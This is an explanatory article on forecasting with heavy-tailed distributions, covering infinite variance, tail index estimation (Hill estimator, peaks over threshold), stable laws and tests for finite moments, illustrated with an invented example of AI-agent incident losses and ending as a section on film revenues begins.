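# Forecasting AI impacts when outcomes may have infinite variance

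## What infinite variance means

The variance of a quantity is the average squared distance of its values from their mean. Most standard forecasting tools depend on it. Its square root, the standard deviation, sets the width of an ordinary error bar, and the variance determines how quickly an average becomes reliable as data accumulate. Some quantities, at least in theory, have infinite variance. Their extreme values are rare but so large that the variance of a sample keeps growing as the sample grows. Mathematicians described such distributions in the 1920s, and researchers have since proposed them for cotton prices, wars and film revenues. Anyone who forecasts the harms and benefits of artificial intelligence now faces the question of whether their variance is also infinite, since a single incident could do more harm than thousands of others combined.

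### One case against the total

Adult heights all fall fairly close to a typical value. M. E. J. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the heights of the tallest and shortest adult men on record as 272 cm and 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. Adding the tallest man to a sample of 1,000 men who average 180 cm would raise the average by less than a millimetre.

A single accident can dominate the average loss per accident. Suppose 1,000 accidents cost $100,000 each and one more costs $1 billion. The average jumps from $100,000 to $1.1 million, and the last accident accounts for about 91% of the total. An analyst who computed the average just before that accident would have had a precise-looking figure that was too low by a factor of eleven.

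Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, makes the same contrast with pairs of people. If two strangers have a combined height of 4.1 metres, which is very unlikely, the most probable split is 2.05 metres each. If two strangers have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most probable split is roughly $35,999,000 and $1,000. Under a normal distribution, probabilities fall so fast that two independent outcomes three standard deviations above the mean have a joint probability of about 1.8 in a million, while one outcome six standard deviations above it has a probability of about one in a billion. A large total of normally distributed quantities therefore almost always comes from several moderately large parts, whereas a large total of wealth, or of many kinds of loss, more likely comes from one huge part.

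### The tail index

The exceedance probability of a threshold x, written P(X > x), is the chance that an outcome is larger than x. A quantile instead starts from a probability and gives a value. The 99% quantile is the value below which 99% of the probability lies, and the median is the 50% quantile. Every distribution has quantiles, however heavy its tail.

A quantity has a power-law tail if, for large x, its exceedance probability follows

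P(X > x) ≈ C · x^(−α)

for some constant C. The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^α, however large x already is. Taleb illustrates this with invented figures for wealth: if 1 person in 250 has more than $2 million, 1 in 1,000 has more than $4 million and 1 in 4,000 more than $8 million, then each doubling divides the proportion by four, so α is 2. In a normal distribution the divisor itself grows, and very large outcomes soon become impossible for practical purposes.

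The simplest case is the Pareto distribution, in which the power law holds exactly from some minimum m upwards, so that P(X > x) = (m/x)^α. Newman points out that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, and the law usually holds only above some threshold. Newman and many other physicists report the exponent of the probability density, which is one larger than the tail index α, so an exponent of 2.5 in such a paper corresponds to a tail index of 1.5.

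### Why the variance can be infinite

The variance is finite only if the average squared outcome is finite. For a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, the density is α · x^(−α−1). If the calculation includes only outcomes up to some cutoff M, the average square is

∫ from 1 to M of x² · α x^(−α−1) dx = α/(2−α) · (M^(2−α) − 1), for α other than 2.

When α is above 2, the power of M is negative, so the term in M shrinks to zero as the cutoff rises and the integral approaches α/(α−2). When α is below 2, the power is positive and the integral grows without limit. At α = 2, the integral equals 2 ln M, which grows slowly but also without limit, so the variance is infinite there too.

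The same calculation with x in place of x² gives the mean, and the boundary moves down to 1. The mean is α/(α−1) when α is above 1 and infinite when α is 1 or below. In general, the average p-th power of a power-law quantity is finite only when p is smaller than α.

A less formal argument gives the same boundaries. If we split the possible outcomes into bands, each running from some value to twice that value, then moving up one band divides the probability by 2^α and multiplies the squared size by 4. Each band therefore contributes 2^(2−α) times as much to the average squared size as the band below it. With α = 2.5 that factor is 0.71, so the contributions shrink from each band to the next. With α = 1.5 it is 1.41, so bands of larger, rarer outcomes add more to the variance.

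Any actual sample has a finite variance, since it is a finite list of finite numbers. As Newman explains, an analyst who draws many samples from a distribution with infinite variance will get an ordinary-looking variance from most of them and an enormous one now and then, so the variance of one sample is no guide to the next. For α = 1.5, the sample variance typically grows with the cube root of the number of observations, so a thousand times as much data gives a variance about ten times as large. Physical and economic limits cap real losses, which makes the variance finite, but it can still be far too unstable to use.

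Newman's estimates, converted to tail indices, fall on both sides of these boundaries. They are about 2.5 for the sales of American bestsellers, 1.3 for the populations of US cities, 1.1 for the fortunes of the richest Americans and 0.8 for the intensity of wars between 1816 and 1980, measured as battle deaths relative to population. Taken at face value, the last figure means that the average intensity of wars is infinite.

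### A running example

Suppose that each incident caused by an AI agent, a system that acts on its own in other people's software and accounts, costs at least $1 million, and that losses follow a Pareto distribution above that minimum. The tail index is either 1.5, which gives infinite variance, or 2.5, which gives finite variance. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Loss per incident (invented) | α = 1.5 | α = 2.5 |
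|---|---|---|
| Median | $1.59m | $1.32m |
| Mean | $3m | $1.67m |
| Standard deviation | infinite | $1.5m |
| 99% quantile | $21.5m | $6.3m |
| Chance of a loss above $100m | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Share of the total from the worst 1% of incidents | about 22% | about 6% |

The table uses two formulas. With a minimum loss of $1 million, a loss exceeds p^(−1/α) million dollars with probability p. Newman shows that the worst fraction p of cases accounts for a share p^(1−1/α) of the total.

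The medians differ by only about a fifth, so a forecaster who had studied typical incidents would find it hard to tell which tail was right. Yet the chance of a loss above $100 million differs by a factor of a hundred. The heavier tail (α = 1.5) also reproduces Taleb's result about wealth. The chance that two given incidents both cost more than $10 million is 1 in 1,000, while the chance that a given incident costs more than $20 million is about 1 in 90.

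Newman gives a formula for the expected largest value in a sample of n cases, which grows as n^(1/α). We can use it to estimate how much of a total comes from the largest case. Among 1,000 incidents with α = 1.5, the largest costs $268 million on average, about 9% of the expected total of $3 billion. With α = 2.5, the largest averages $24 million, or 1.4% of the expected total.

In the running example with α = 1.5, the largest incident's share of the total shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of incidents, so a thousand times as many incidents would bring it from 9% to 0.9%. Because the share shrinks this slowly, two statements that seem to conflict are both right at the sizes they consider. In a later edition of his 1963 paper on cotton prices, Benoit Mandelbrot wrote that under infinite variance the largest of many terms in a sum makes up an appreciable proportion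 of it. Bouchaud's *Power-laws in economy and finance* states that for any tail index above 1 the richest individual's share falls to zero as the population grows.

No number of incidents is enough to make the sample variance stable. If losses have a tail index of 1.5, their squares have a tail index of 0.75. Bouchaud found that when the index is below 1, a few cases make up a share of the total that doesn't shrink toward zero as cases accumulate. A handful of incidents therefore determines the sample variance whether the record contains a hundred incidents or a million. Taleb found an extreme version of this problem in the fourth powers of financial data, which the usual measure of tail heaviness depends on. In about 55 years of S&P 500 data, one observation supplied about 80% of the sum of the fourth powers. Under a normal distribution, its share would have been under 1%.

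### Tails that resemble power laws

Power laws are one of several classes of heavy-tailed distribution. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if its exceedance probability eventually falls more slowly than that of any exponential distribution. Lognormal and stretched exponential distributions are two other common families that meet this definition. The logarithm of a lognormal quantity is normally distributed. A stretched exponential has an exceedance probability of exp(−(x/s)^c), where s sets the scale and c lies between 0 and 1.

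Lognormals and stretched exponentials have finite moments of every order, including the mean and variance. For a lognormal whose logarithm has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the p-th moment is exp(pμ + p²σ²/2), which is finite for any p. On a plot with logarithmic axes, a power-law tail is a straight line of slope −α. A lognormal or stretched-exponential tail bends downwards, so its apparent tail index rises as the outcomes get larger and eventually exceeds any fixed value.

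The bend can be very hard to see. Between the 90% and 99% quantiles, a lognormal fitted to match the running example (a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5) at those two points has quantiles within about 9% of the Pareto's, a gap that a few hundred observations could not reveal. Further out, the difference is large. The loss that one incident in 10,000 exceeds is $464 million under the Pareto distribution and $167 million under the lognormal. The lognormal's standard deviation is about $6 million, while the Pareto's is infinite.

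Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, examined this ambiguity in 24 data sets that researchers had described as power laws. They found the power law convincing only for the frequencies of words in English text, where it fit excellently and no alternative had support. Wars, cities, book sales and terrorist attacks plausibly followed power laws, but by most of the tests they plausibly followed lognormals too. An infinite average is therefore only one of several plausible readings of the war data. Laherrère and Sornette (1998), in *Stretched exponential distributions in Nature and Economy*, fitted stretched exponentials reasonably well to all ten data sets they tried, and observed that supposed power laws often look straight only over a limited range. Nair and colleagues describe a pattern recurring in many fields, in which early work uses intuitive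 but flawed methods to claim that heavy tails are everywhere, and more careful statistics later overturn some of those claims.

Taleb warns that a lognormal with a large σ behaves in practice like a very heavy-tailed distribution, even though its variance is finite. The choice between a lognormal and a power law matters most for outcomes larger than any yet observed, where the data are least informative. Estimating the power law's tail exponent α from a sample is also difficult.

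### Sums and stable laws

Much of statistics treats totals and averages as approximately normal, which the central limit theorem justifies. If you add up n independent draws from one distribution with finite variance, subtract the expected total and divide by √n, the result approaches a normal distribution as n grows, whatever the shape of the original distribution. This is why an error bar of two standard errors on either side of an estimate contains the true value about 95% of the time, and why halving the error takes four times as much data.

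If the variance is infinite, dividing by √n no longer works, because the total's fluctuations grow faster than √n. A different scaling does work, and it leads to the stable distributions, which Paul Lévy characterised in the 1920s. *Stable Distributions* (Nolan, 2018) defines them by a property that the normal distribution also has. If X₁ and X₂ are independent copies of a stable quantity X, any sum of them with positive weights has the same distribution as X, apart from a change of scale and a shift.

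Four parameters identify a stable law:

- The index α runs from just above 0 up to 2. The value 2 gives the normal distribution, the only stable law with finite variance. Below 2, the law has a power-law tail with tail index α on at least one side.
- The skewness β runs from −1 to 1. At 0 the distribution is symmetric, and at 1 only the upper tail is a power law.
- The scale γ measures spread. It takes over the role of the standard deviation.
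- The location δ shifts the whole distribution along the axis.

When two independent normal quantities are added, their variances add. For independent stable quantities with the same α, the scales combine as γ^α = γ₁^α + γ₂^α, so the sum of n such terms, each with scale γ, has scale n^(1/α)γ. Only a few stable laws have closed-form densities. The best known after the normal is the Cauchy distribution, with α = 1. In its standard form it exceeds 3 about 10% of the time, against 0.13% for the standard normal.

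Under the generalised central limit theorem, if the rescaled sum of independent draws from one distribution has a limiting distribution as the number of draws grows, that limit is a stable law. *Generalised central limit theorems for growth rate distribution of complex systems* (2013) gives a rule for quantities with power-law tails. The limit has the same α as the individual terms when their tail index is 2 or less, and is normal when the index is greater than 2. At exactly 2, the limit is still normal even though the terms have infinite variance, but the scaling changes slightly. The relative weights of the two tails determine β.

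A quantity with a power-law tail need not be stable. The Pareto losses of the running example are not, because adding two of them changes the shape of the distribution. The density of a single loss is highest at the $1 million minimum and falls from there, whereas the density of the sum of two is zero at its minimum of $2 million, then rises and falls. As the number of incidents grows, though, the total approaches a stable law with α = 1.5 and, since losses have no lower tail, β = 1. If α were 2.5, the total would approach a normal distribution instead. The middle of the distribution converges first, and Taleb stresses that the far tails of a large but finite sum remain heavier than normal, which matters when forecasting the worst year instead of the typical one.

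Mandelbrot brought this theory into economics with *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices* (1963), which applied it to changes in the price of cotton. He credited the mathematics to Lévy and to a later treatise by Boris Gnedenko and Andrey Kolmogorov. He plotted the running average of squared daily changes and found that it did not seem to approach any limit, although the sample was enormous by the standards of economics. Daily changes around 1900, daily changes around 1950 and monthly changes from 1880 to 1940 all had distributions of nearly the same shape, close to a stable law with α = 1.7. Under that model, the typical price change over T days grows as T^(1/1.7), so the typical change over 25 days is about 6.6 times the typical daily change, compared with 5 times under the normal model.

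His argument assumed that successive daily changes were independent, and he acknowledged that it would need revising when someone improved on that assumption. The result also does not hold for every market. Bouchaud reports a tail index close to 5 for short-term movements of the S&P 500 between 1991 and 1995, well above 2, the threshold for finite variance.

### How slowly an average settles

The sum of n draws with tail index α between 1 and 2 fluctuates by an amount proportional to n^(1/α). Dividing by n shows that the typical error of the sample mean shrinks in proportion to n^(1/α−1). "Typical error" here means something like the width of the interval that contains the middle half of the possible averages, because the average also has infinite variance and therefore no finite standard error.

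| Tail index α | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| above 2 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1.75 | 5 times | about 215 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 1.1 | about 2,000 times | 100 billion times |

These multiples describe large samples and leave out the initial size of the error. Taleb accounts for both by calculating how many draws from a symmetric stable distribution give an average as reliable as that of 30 draws from a normal distribution. At α = 1.5, it takes 567 draws, or 737 if only one tail is heavy. The convergence rate alone would require 164. The rest are needed because, at equal scale, the heavier-tailed distribution starts with a larger average error. At α = 1.25, it takes more than half a million draws.

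The average loss observed in a long record of incidents is also more likely to be too low than too high. Nolan shows that a stable law with α between 1 and 2 and a heavy tail only on the upper side has a probability of 1/α of falling below its own mean. The observed average is therefore too low about two times in three when α = 1.5, and about ten times in eleven when α = 1.1. Collecting more incidents makes the shortfall smaller but no less common, and the correction comes from one very bad incident.

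At α = 1, averaging stops helping. The mean of a thousand Cauchy draws has exactly the same distribution as one draw. When α is below 1, averages become more erratic as the sample grows.

Even when the tail index is above 2, the variance can be hard to estimate. With α = 2.5, the mean loss in the running example converges at the ordinary rate, and the standard deviation is $1.5 million. But estimating that standard deviation from data means averaging squared losses, whose tail index is only 1.25. By the same rule, halving the error in the estimated variance takes 32 times as many incidents.

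## Estimating how heavy a tail is

Whether the variance is finite depends on the tail index α, which an analyst has to estimate from the available record. The variance is finite if α is above 2 and infinite if it is below 2. With a list of incidents and their losses, the analyst usually starts by plotting the losses and checking how much of the total comes from the largest one. The next steps are to choose a threshold above which the tail looks like a power law, estimate α from the losses above it, test whether another distribution fits as well, and report an interval for α. Most of these steps can go wrong in well-known ways, and the errors are often large enough to move the estimate from one side of 2 to the other.

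### Plots and their limits

A rank plot orders the n losses from largest to smallest and plots i/n against the size of the i-th largest loss. Since a fraction i/n of the losses are at least that large, i/n estimates the probability that a loss is at least that large. On logarithmic axes, a power-law tail makes the plot a straight line of slope −α, and a clear downward bend counts against a power law. Many researchers also fit a line to the plot by least squares, read α off the slope, and cite a high R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) as confirmation of a power law.

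A high R² is weak evidence, partly because each point on the plot also counts every larger loss. Neighbouring points therefore move together, and the plot looks smoother than it would with independent measurements. Distributions with finite variance also produce nearly straight plots. The lognormal matched to the running example in the previous section, at the 90% and 99% quantiles, has finite variance. But a straight line fitted to its top tenth has an R² of about 0.99 and a slope that implies α = 1.65, which would mean infinite variance.

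In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman drew samples of 100 values from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three looked roughly straight on a log-log plot. They say a low R² is grounds for rejecting a power law, but that R² is rarely low, whatever the true distribution.

The fitted slope can also be badly wrong. Clauset and colleagues simulated 10,000 values with a true tail index of 1.5. Lines fitted to two kinds of histogram gave 0.39 and 0.19. A line fitted to the rank plot gave 1.487, which is close, but it missed the true value by more than forty times the regression's stated error of 0.0003. In *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, Goldstein, Morris and Yen also found bias in the usual graphical methods and got more accurate results from maximum likelihood.

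Another quick check is to track the largest loss as a share of the total as the record grows, and the largest squared loss as a share of the sum of squares. If the mean of the squares is finite, the second share tends to zero. In the running example with α = 1.5, that mean is infinite, and the sum of the squares averages about four times the largest square however long the record becomes. One incident therefore supplies a quarter or more of the sum on average. With α = 2.5 the share does shrink, but a thousand times as many incidents only reduce it to about a quarter of what it was. A large share in a record of a few hundred incidents is therefore compatible with either tail.

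### The Hill estimator

The standard estimator of α uses only the losses above a threshold u. If the tail is a power law from u upwards, a loss above u has the density α u^α x^(−α−1). For k such losses, x₁ to x_k, the logarithm of the likelihood (the probability density of the data, considered as a function of α) is

ln L(α) = k ln α − α Σ ln(x_i/u) − Σ ln x_i.

The slope of this function with respect to α is k/α − Σ ln(x_i/u). Setting the slope to zero gives the most likely value:

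α̂ = k / Σ ln(x_i/u).

The Hill estimator of the tail index α, published by Bruce Hill in 1975, divides each value above a threshold by the threshold, averages the natural logarithms of these ratios, and takes the reciprocal. Suppose five incidents cost more than $10 million, at $12, $14, $18, $25 and $60 million. The logarithms of their ratios to the threshold add up to 3.81, so α̂ is 5/3.81, or 1.31.

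For a Pareto distribution, P(X > x) falls as x^(−α), so the chance that ln(X/u) is above t is e^(−αt). The logarithms therefore follow an exponential distribution whose mean and standard deviation are both 1/α, and an average of k of them has a relative error of 1/√k. The estimate α̂ is the reciprocal of this average and has the same relative error when k is large, so its standard error is α/√k. The exponent α is easier to estimate than the mean or variance of the same losses because the ordinary central limit theorem applies to the logarithms, which have finite variance even when the losses don't.

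For the five incidents above, the standard error is 0.59 and a rough 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 2.5, so the true distribution could have an infinite mean or a finite variance. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 exceedances for a reliable estimate. In small samples, the estimator also overestimates the tail exponent, on average by a factor of k/(k−1).

To rule out α = 2, the interval's upper end must be below 2. For an estimate of 1.8, that means 1.96 × 1.8/√k must be less than 0.2, which takes about 310 exceedances. For an estimate of 1.9, it takes about 1,400. These figures are optimistic because the estimate varies from sample to sample. If the true index is 1.8, about half of all records with 310 exceedances will give an interval that includes 2.

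| True α | Exceedances for an even chance of excluding 2 | Exceedances for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 35 | about 80 |
| 1.8 | about 310 | about 660 |
| 1.9 | about 1,400 | about 2,900 |
| 2.5 | about 100 | about 180 |

These counts include only losses above the threshold. If the power law holds only for the largest tenth of incidents, the full record must contain ten times as many, or about 3,100 incidents for an even chance of distinguishing a tail exponent of 1.8 from 2.

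The formula above needs a correction for whole-number data, such as deaths or people affected. When Clauset and colleagues applied it without one to whole numbers with a true tail index of 1.5 and a minimum of 1, they got an estimate of 3.46. Replacing u with u − ½ removes most of the error, and the estimate is accurate to about 1% when the threshold is 6 or more.

### Choosing the threshold

The formula for α̂ requires a choice of threshold. A low threshold biases the estimate by including losses from the body of the distribution, which don't follow the power law. A high threshold leaves few losses to estimate from, so the error is large. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, reviewed more than 40 ways of making this choice. They found none entirely satisfactory, and they doubt that a correct threshold exists, because in most data the tail shape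 emerges gradually.

The traditional tool is the Hill plot, which shows the estimate for every possible number of exceedances k. The analyst looks for a range of k where the curve is flat. Successive estimates share almost all their data, so the curve wanders like a random walk and can have flat stretches and sharp turns that mean nothing. Belzile and Davison advise plotting against the logarithm of k, which gives more room to the highest thresholds, and possibly smoothing the curve.

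A curve may also have no flat part. The table below gives the Hill estimates for very large samples from the Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and from the lognormal that resembles it.

| Share of incidents above the threshold | Pareto | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.1% | 1.5 | 2.5 |

For lognormal data, the estimated tail exponent rises steadily with the threshold, because the lognormal's tail keeps getting thinner. Detecting this rise takes a long record. With 1,000 incidents, the estimate would be roughly 1.4 ± 0.1 from the largest 10% and 2.0 ± 0.6 from the largest 1% (plus or minus one standard error), and a constant exponent of 1.5 fits both. With 10,000 incidents, the second estimate would be 2.0 ± 0.2, and the rise would start to be detectable.

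Belzile and Davison compared the selection rules on 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua, recorded between 1878 and 2016. Among the rules built on the Hill estimator, one kept 10 exceedances and implied a tail index of 5, while another kept 548 and implied an index just under 2. The first rule gave an estimate of 114 mm for the 100-year rainfall, the daily total that a summer has a 1% chance of exceeding, and the second gave 348 mm. Rainfall probably has finite variance, but an analyst who used only the second rule would have concluded that the variance was infinite.

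Clauset and colleagues proposed one of the most popular automatic rules for choosing the threshold. For each candidate threshold, the analyst fits a power law to the losses above it and measures the largest vertical gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). The analyst then chooses the threshold with the smallest gap. In simulations designed to be difficult, the rule worked well with about 1,000 or more observations in the tail. Belzile and Davison cite later work by Drees and colleagues showing that the rule tends to set the threshold too high and produces a larger error than the best choice of k would.

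The interval for α should reflect uncertainty about the threshold, which the formula α/√k leaves out. Clauset and colleagues recommend a bootstrap, in which the analyst resamples the data with replacement many times and chooses the threshold and estimates α again each time. The spread of the estimates then reflects both sources of error. For their data on the sizes of email address books, with a tail index of 2.5 and 196 exceedances, the formula gives an error of 0.18 and an interval from about 2.1 to 2.9, which excludes infinite variance. They report an error of 0.6, which widens the interval to between 1.3 and 3.7 and so allows for infinite variance.

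*Adaptive tail index estimation* (2025) treats the choice of k as a major bottleneck in applying the theory and offers a data-driven estimator with finite-sample guarantees. *Nonlinear Reduced-Bias Extreme Value Index Estimators* (2026) compares alternatives to the Hill estimator that aim to remove its bias. Such corrections usually depend on how fast the distribution approaches its power law, and Belzile and Davison found estimates of that speed far too noisy to be useful. In their simulations, methods that fixed the speed at a plausible value did better. In *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026), Bladt and Øhlenschlæger obtain a family of estimators, including Hill's, by optimising forecast scores on the exceedances.

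No rule for choosing the threshold is reliable on its own, so an analyst should show the estimate for a range of thresholds. If α̂ crosses 2 within that range, the analyst should report that too.

### Peaks over threshold

The Hill estimate also changes when a constant is added to every loss, even though the tail index stays the same. Suppose that every incident in the running example with α = 1.5 also incurs a fixed $5 million in legal costs. The Hill estimate from the top tenth of incidents rises from 1.5 to about 2.4, wrongly suggesting that the variance is finite. *Shifted Hill's Estimator for Heavy Tails*, by Aban and Meerschaert, modifies the estimator to remove this sensitivity.

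The more common remedy is to fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed the threshold. This is the peaks-over-threshold method. Under mild conditions, if u is high enough,

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ depends on the threshold, but the shape ξ doesn't. When ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ, so the variance is infinite when ξ is at least 0.5. When ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and when ξ is negative, the losses have a finite maximum. The Hill estimator assumes a power-law tail, whereas this method also allows for exponential and bounded tails. Adding a fixed amount to every loss shifts the threshold by that amount without changing σ or ξ.

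This flexibility makes the estimate less precise. For large k, the error in ξ is (1 + ξ)/√k under the generalised Pareto fit and ξ/√k under the Hill estimator. The generalised Pareto error in α is therefore α + 1 times the Hill error. At α = 1.8 the ratio is 2.8, so separating 1.8 from 2 takes about eight times as many exceedances, roughly 2,400 instead of 310.

The trade can still be worthwhile for forecasting large losses. On the Padua rainfall data, the rules that used the generalised Pareto distribution chose thresholds leaving from 34 to 663 exceedances, yet their estimates of the 100-year rainfall all fell between 108 and 125 mm. Errors in ξ and σ partly cancel when they are combined into a quantile. However, Belzile and Davison found that the method performs worse when ξ is 0.5 or more, which is when the variance is infinite. They describe such values as rare in applications.

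### Testing the rivals

An estimate of α doesn't show whether the tail is a power law, since the formula returns a number for any data. Clauset and colleagues use two tests to check, including one for goodness of fit. For that test, they measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the data and the fitted power law. They then generate thousands of artificial data sets from that power law, and fit and measure each one in the same way. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets that lie further from their own fits than the real data do from the power law fitted to them. They reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. Of their 24 data sets, 17 passed. The fortunes of the richest Americans, whose tail index Newman put at 1.1, were among the seven that failed.

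Passing means little when data are scarce. In simulations with 100 observations or fewer, samples from lognormal and exponential distributions usually passed too.

Their likelihood-ratio test compares the power law with a rival. For each of the n observations, the analyst subtracts the log density under the fitted rival from the log density under the fitted power law. The sum of these differences, R, is positive if the power law fits better. If the two models fit equally well and n is large, R is approximately normal, with a standard deviation √n times that of a single difference. An R that is small in magnitude compared with this standard deviation favours neither model.

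For the intensity of wars, the ratio ruled out an exponential tail. The lognormal fitted slightly better than the power law, but the test couldn't separate them (p = 0.46). The same comparison for city populations gave a p-value of 0.93. The stretched exponential was easier to distinguish from the power law, fitting worse on book sales and much better on earthquakes and forest fires. On simulated data, choosing a distribution only when p was small cut the rate of wrong classifications to a few per thousand.

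Clauset and colleagues also tested a power law with an exponential cutoff, in which the density follows a power law up to some scale and then falls much faster. It fitted better than the pure power law for almost a dozen of the data sets, including earthquakes, solar flares and forest fires. Such a distribution has a finite variance whatever its power-law exponent, so a long, straight section of a rank plot with a slope shallower than −2 doesn't establish that the variance is infinite.

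They advise that, when the tests are inconclusive, researchers consider how the outcomes arise. For example, a process that multiplies many independent factors favours a lognormal distribution, and a known limit on losses favours a distribution with a cutoff.

### Fitting a stable law

All the methods so far discard most of the data. A stable law describes the whole distribution, and an analyst can fit its four parameters by maximum likelihood or by matching sample quantiles. *A Split-Sample Approach for Estimating the Stability Index of a Stable Distribution* (Samaratunga and Potgieter, 2017) introduces another method, which repeatedly splits the sample in two. If the losses are stable, using every observation gives a more precise estimate of α.

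If the data do not follow a stable law, the fitted α can be misleading. The normal distribution is the only stable law with finite variance, so no stable law matches data that have heavier tails but finite variance, such as a quantity with a tail index of 4. The best-fitting stable law will usually have an α below 2, because within the family only a smaller α produces more outliers. DuMouchel (1983), in *Estimating the Stable Index α in Order to Measure Tail Thickness*, analysed the practice of fitting a stable law to data with outliers and inferring infinite variance from an estimate well below 2. He showed that when the true distribution is not stable, the fitted α is not a robust measure of how fast the tail falls. The fit depends mostly on the middle of the distribution, where most observations lie.

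An estimate from the tail alone can also err in the opposite direction, making the tail look lighter than it is. McCulloch (1997), in *Measuring Tail Thickness to Estimate the Stable Index Alpha*, showed that tail-index estimates above 2 are to be expected even from stable laws with α as low as 1.65. Such estimates are therefore not valid evidence against stable laws with infinite variance, though economists often cited them as such. When α is close to 2, the middle of a stable law looks nearly normal and the power law appears only far out. At α = 1.8, the power law describes roughly the outermost 1% of outcomes on each side, so an estimate from the top tenth includes a region where probabilities fall faster than in the true tail. McCulloch's stable fit to stock returns gave an α of 1.845.

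A stable fit can give an α below 2 when the variance is finite, and a tail estimate can be above 2 when the variance is infinite. The dispute over film revenues is partly about this difference between methods. An analyst who fits a stable law should check it against both the tail and totals. If losses follow a stable law, weekly and monthly totals should have the same α as single incidents, but if the variance is finite, the fitted α should drift towards 2 as the totals cover longer periods.

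The α of a stable distribution cannot exceed 2, so for normal data, where α = 2, the estimates cluster at or near that limit and the usual formula for their error fails. Dufour and Kurz-Kim (2010) use the problem of distinguishing α < 2 from α = 2 to illustrate why exact confidence intervals for finite samples matter.

### Testing directly for a finite variance

Some tests check whether a given moment is finite without estimating α. Trapani (2016), in *Testing for (In)Finite Moments*, starts from the assumption that the moment is infinite and looks for evidence against it. The test uses the fact that, as data accumulate, the sample version of an infinite moment grows without limit, while that of a finite moment settles.

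1. Compute the sample moment m, rescaled so that it doesn't depend on the unit of measurement.
2. Draw a set of random numbers from a standard normal distribution and multiply each by the square root of e^m.
3. Count how many of the results fall below a small fixed number, such as 1.

If the true moment is infinite, m is huge, and the multiplied numbers spread so widely that 1 is close to their centre relative to their spread, so about half fall below 1. If the moment is finite, their spread is limited and noticeably more than half fall below 1. A count far enough from half is evidence that the moment is finite.

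Trapani tested the method on simulated data from Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with power-law tails. With 500 observations, the test detected a finite fourth moment more than half the time. A simple test based on the Hill estimator needed 10,000 observations to do the same. He then applied his test to 1,499 daily returns of nine British financial companies. The variance appeared finite for all nine, the third moment infinite for seven and the fourth infinite for all nine. The R package *finity*, by Heinrich and Winkler (2023), implements the test.

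The analyst generates the random numbers in step 2, so two people can run the test on the same data and reach different conclusions. The result can also depend on the starting assumption. Trapani describes an earlier test by Igor Fedotenkov that assumes the moment is finite and looks for evidence that it is infinite. With little data, a test usually fails to reject its starting assumption, so the two tests can give opposite answers about the same short record. Trapani also warns that testing for infinity with a finite sample is conceptually unclear. He argues that in practice the test shows whether a moment is small enough for a researcher to treat it as finite.

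Such tests need assumptions about the tail. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that no useful test of a mean exists without them. Lecture notes titled *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level* give a version of the theorem for a set of distributions that all have finite means, where the set includes every possible value of the mean and every mixture of its members. If a test wrongly rejects a true value of the mean at most 5% of the time for every distribution in the set, then it also rejects a false value at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

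The proof adds a loss so rare that the sample will probably miss it, but so large that it changes the mean. In the running example with α = 2.5, the mean loss is $1.67 million and the standard deviation is $1.5 million. If one incident in a million instead costs $1 trillion, the mean rises by $1 million and the standard deviation rises to about $1 billion. A record of 1,000 incidents has a 99.9% chance of containing no such loss, in which case it looks exactly like a record from the original distribution. Making the extra loss rarer and larger can raise the mean by any amount while almost certainly leaving the sample unchanged.

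The theorem holds even if every distribution in the set has finite variance, or finite moments of every order. Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* that it also rules out any guaranteed upper limit on the variance. The same mixing argument applies to tests for finite variance, since the rare component could itself have infinite variance.

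Estimating α avoids the impossibility by assuming that the tail has the same shape beyond the data as within them. That assumption can be reasonable, but the data can't confirm it.

### When the interval includes 2

Suppose a record has 60 incidents that cost more than $10 million, and their losses give an α̂ of 2.2, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 2.8. A forecaster could defensibly report that, if losses above $10 million follow a power law, their tail index is probably between 1.6 and 2.8, and that their variance could be finite or infinite because the interval includes values on both sides of 2. The forecaster should also report the threshold, the number of losses above it, the range of estimates at other thresholds, and whether a lognormal fits about as well.

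It also helps to report what each end of the interval implies. With a tail exponent of 1.6, an incident above $10 million has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of costing more than $1 billion. With an exponent of 2.8, the chance is about 1 in 400,000. The point estimate of 2.2 gives 1 in 25,000, but using it alone understates the risk. If the forecaster considers all three values equally likely, the average chance is about 1 in 4,500, more than five times as high, because the heaviest tail contributes almost all of the average.

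For most purposes, whether α is above or below 2 matters less than how close it is to 2. With α = 2.1 the variance is finite, but the squared losses have a tail index of only 1.05, and halving the error in the estimated variance takes about two million times as much data. A forecaster whose interval for α includes 2, or starts just above it, should not base error bars on the sample standard deviation.

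## What film revenues show

Film revenue is a good test of these methods. Economists have records for thousands of films, all in the same unit, and have argued over them for decades. Some of the studies below use the same 2,000 or so films and still disagree about whether the variance is infinite.

The screenwriter William Goldman wrote in 1983 that in the film business "nobody knows anything". De Vany and Walls (1999) gave this remark a statistical meaning in *Uncertainty in the Movie Industry*, arguing that film revenue has infinite variance and that forecasts of it therefore have "zero precision".

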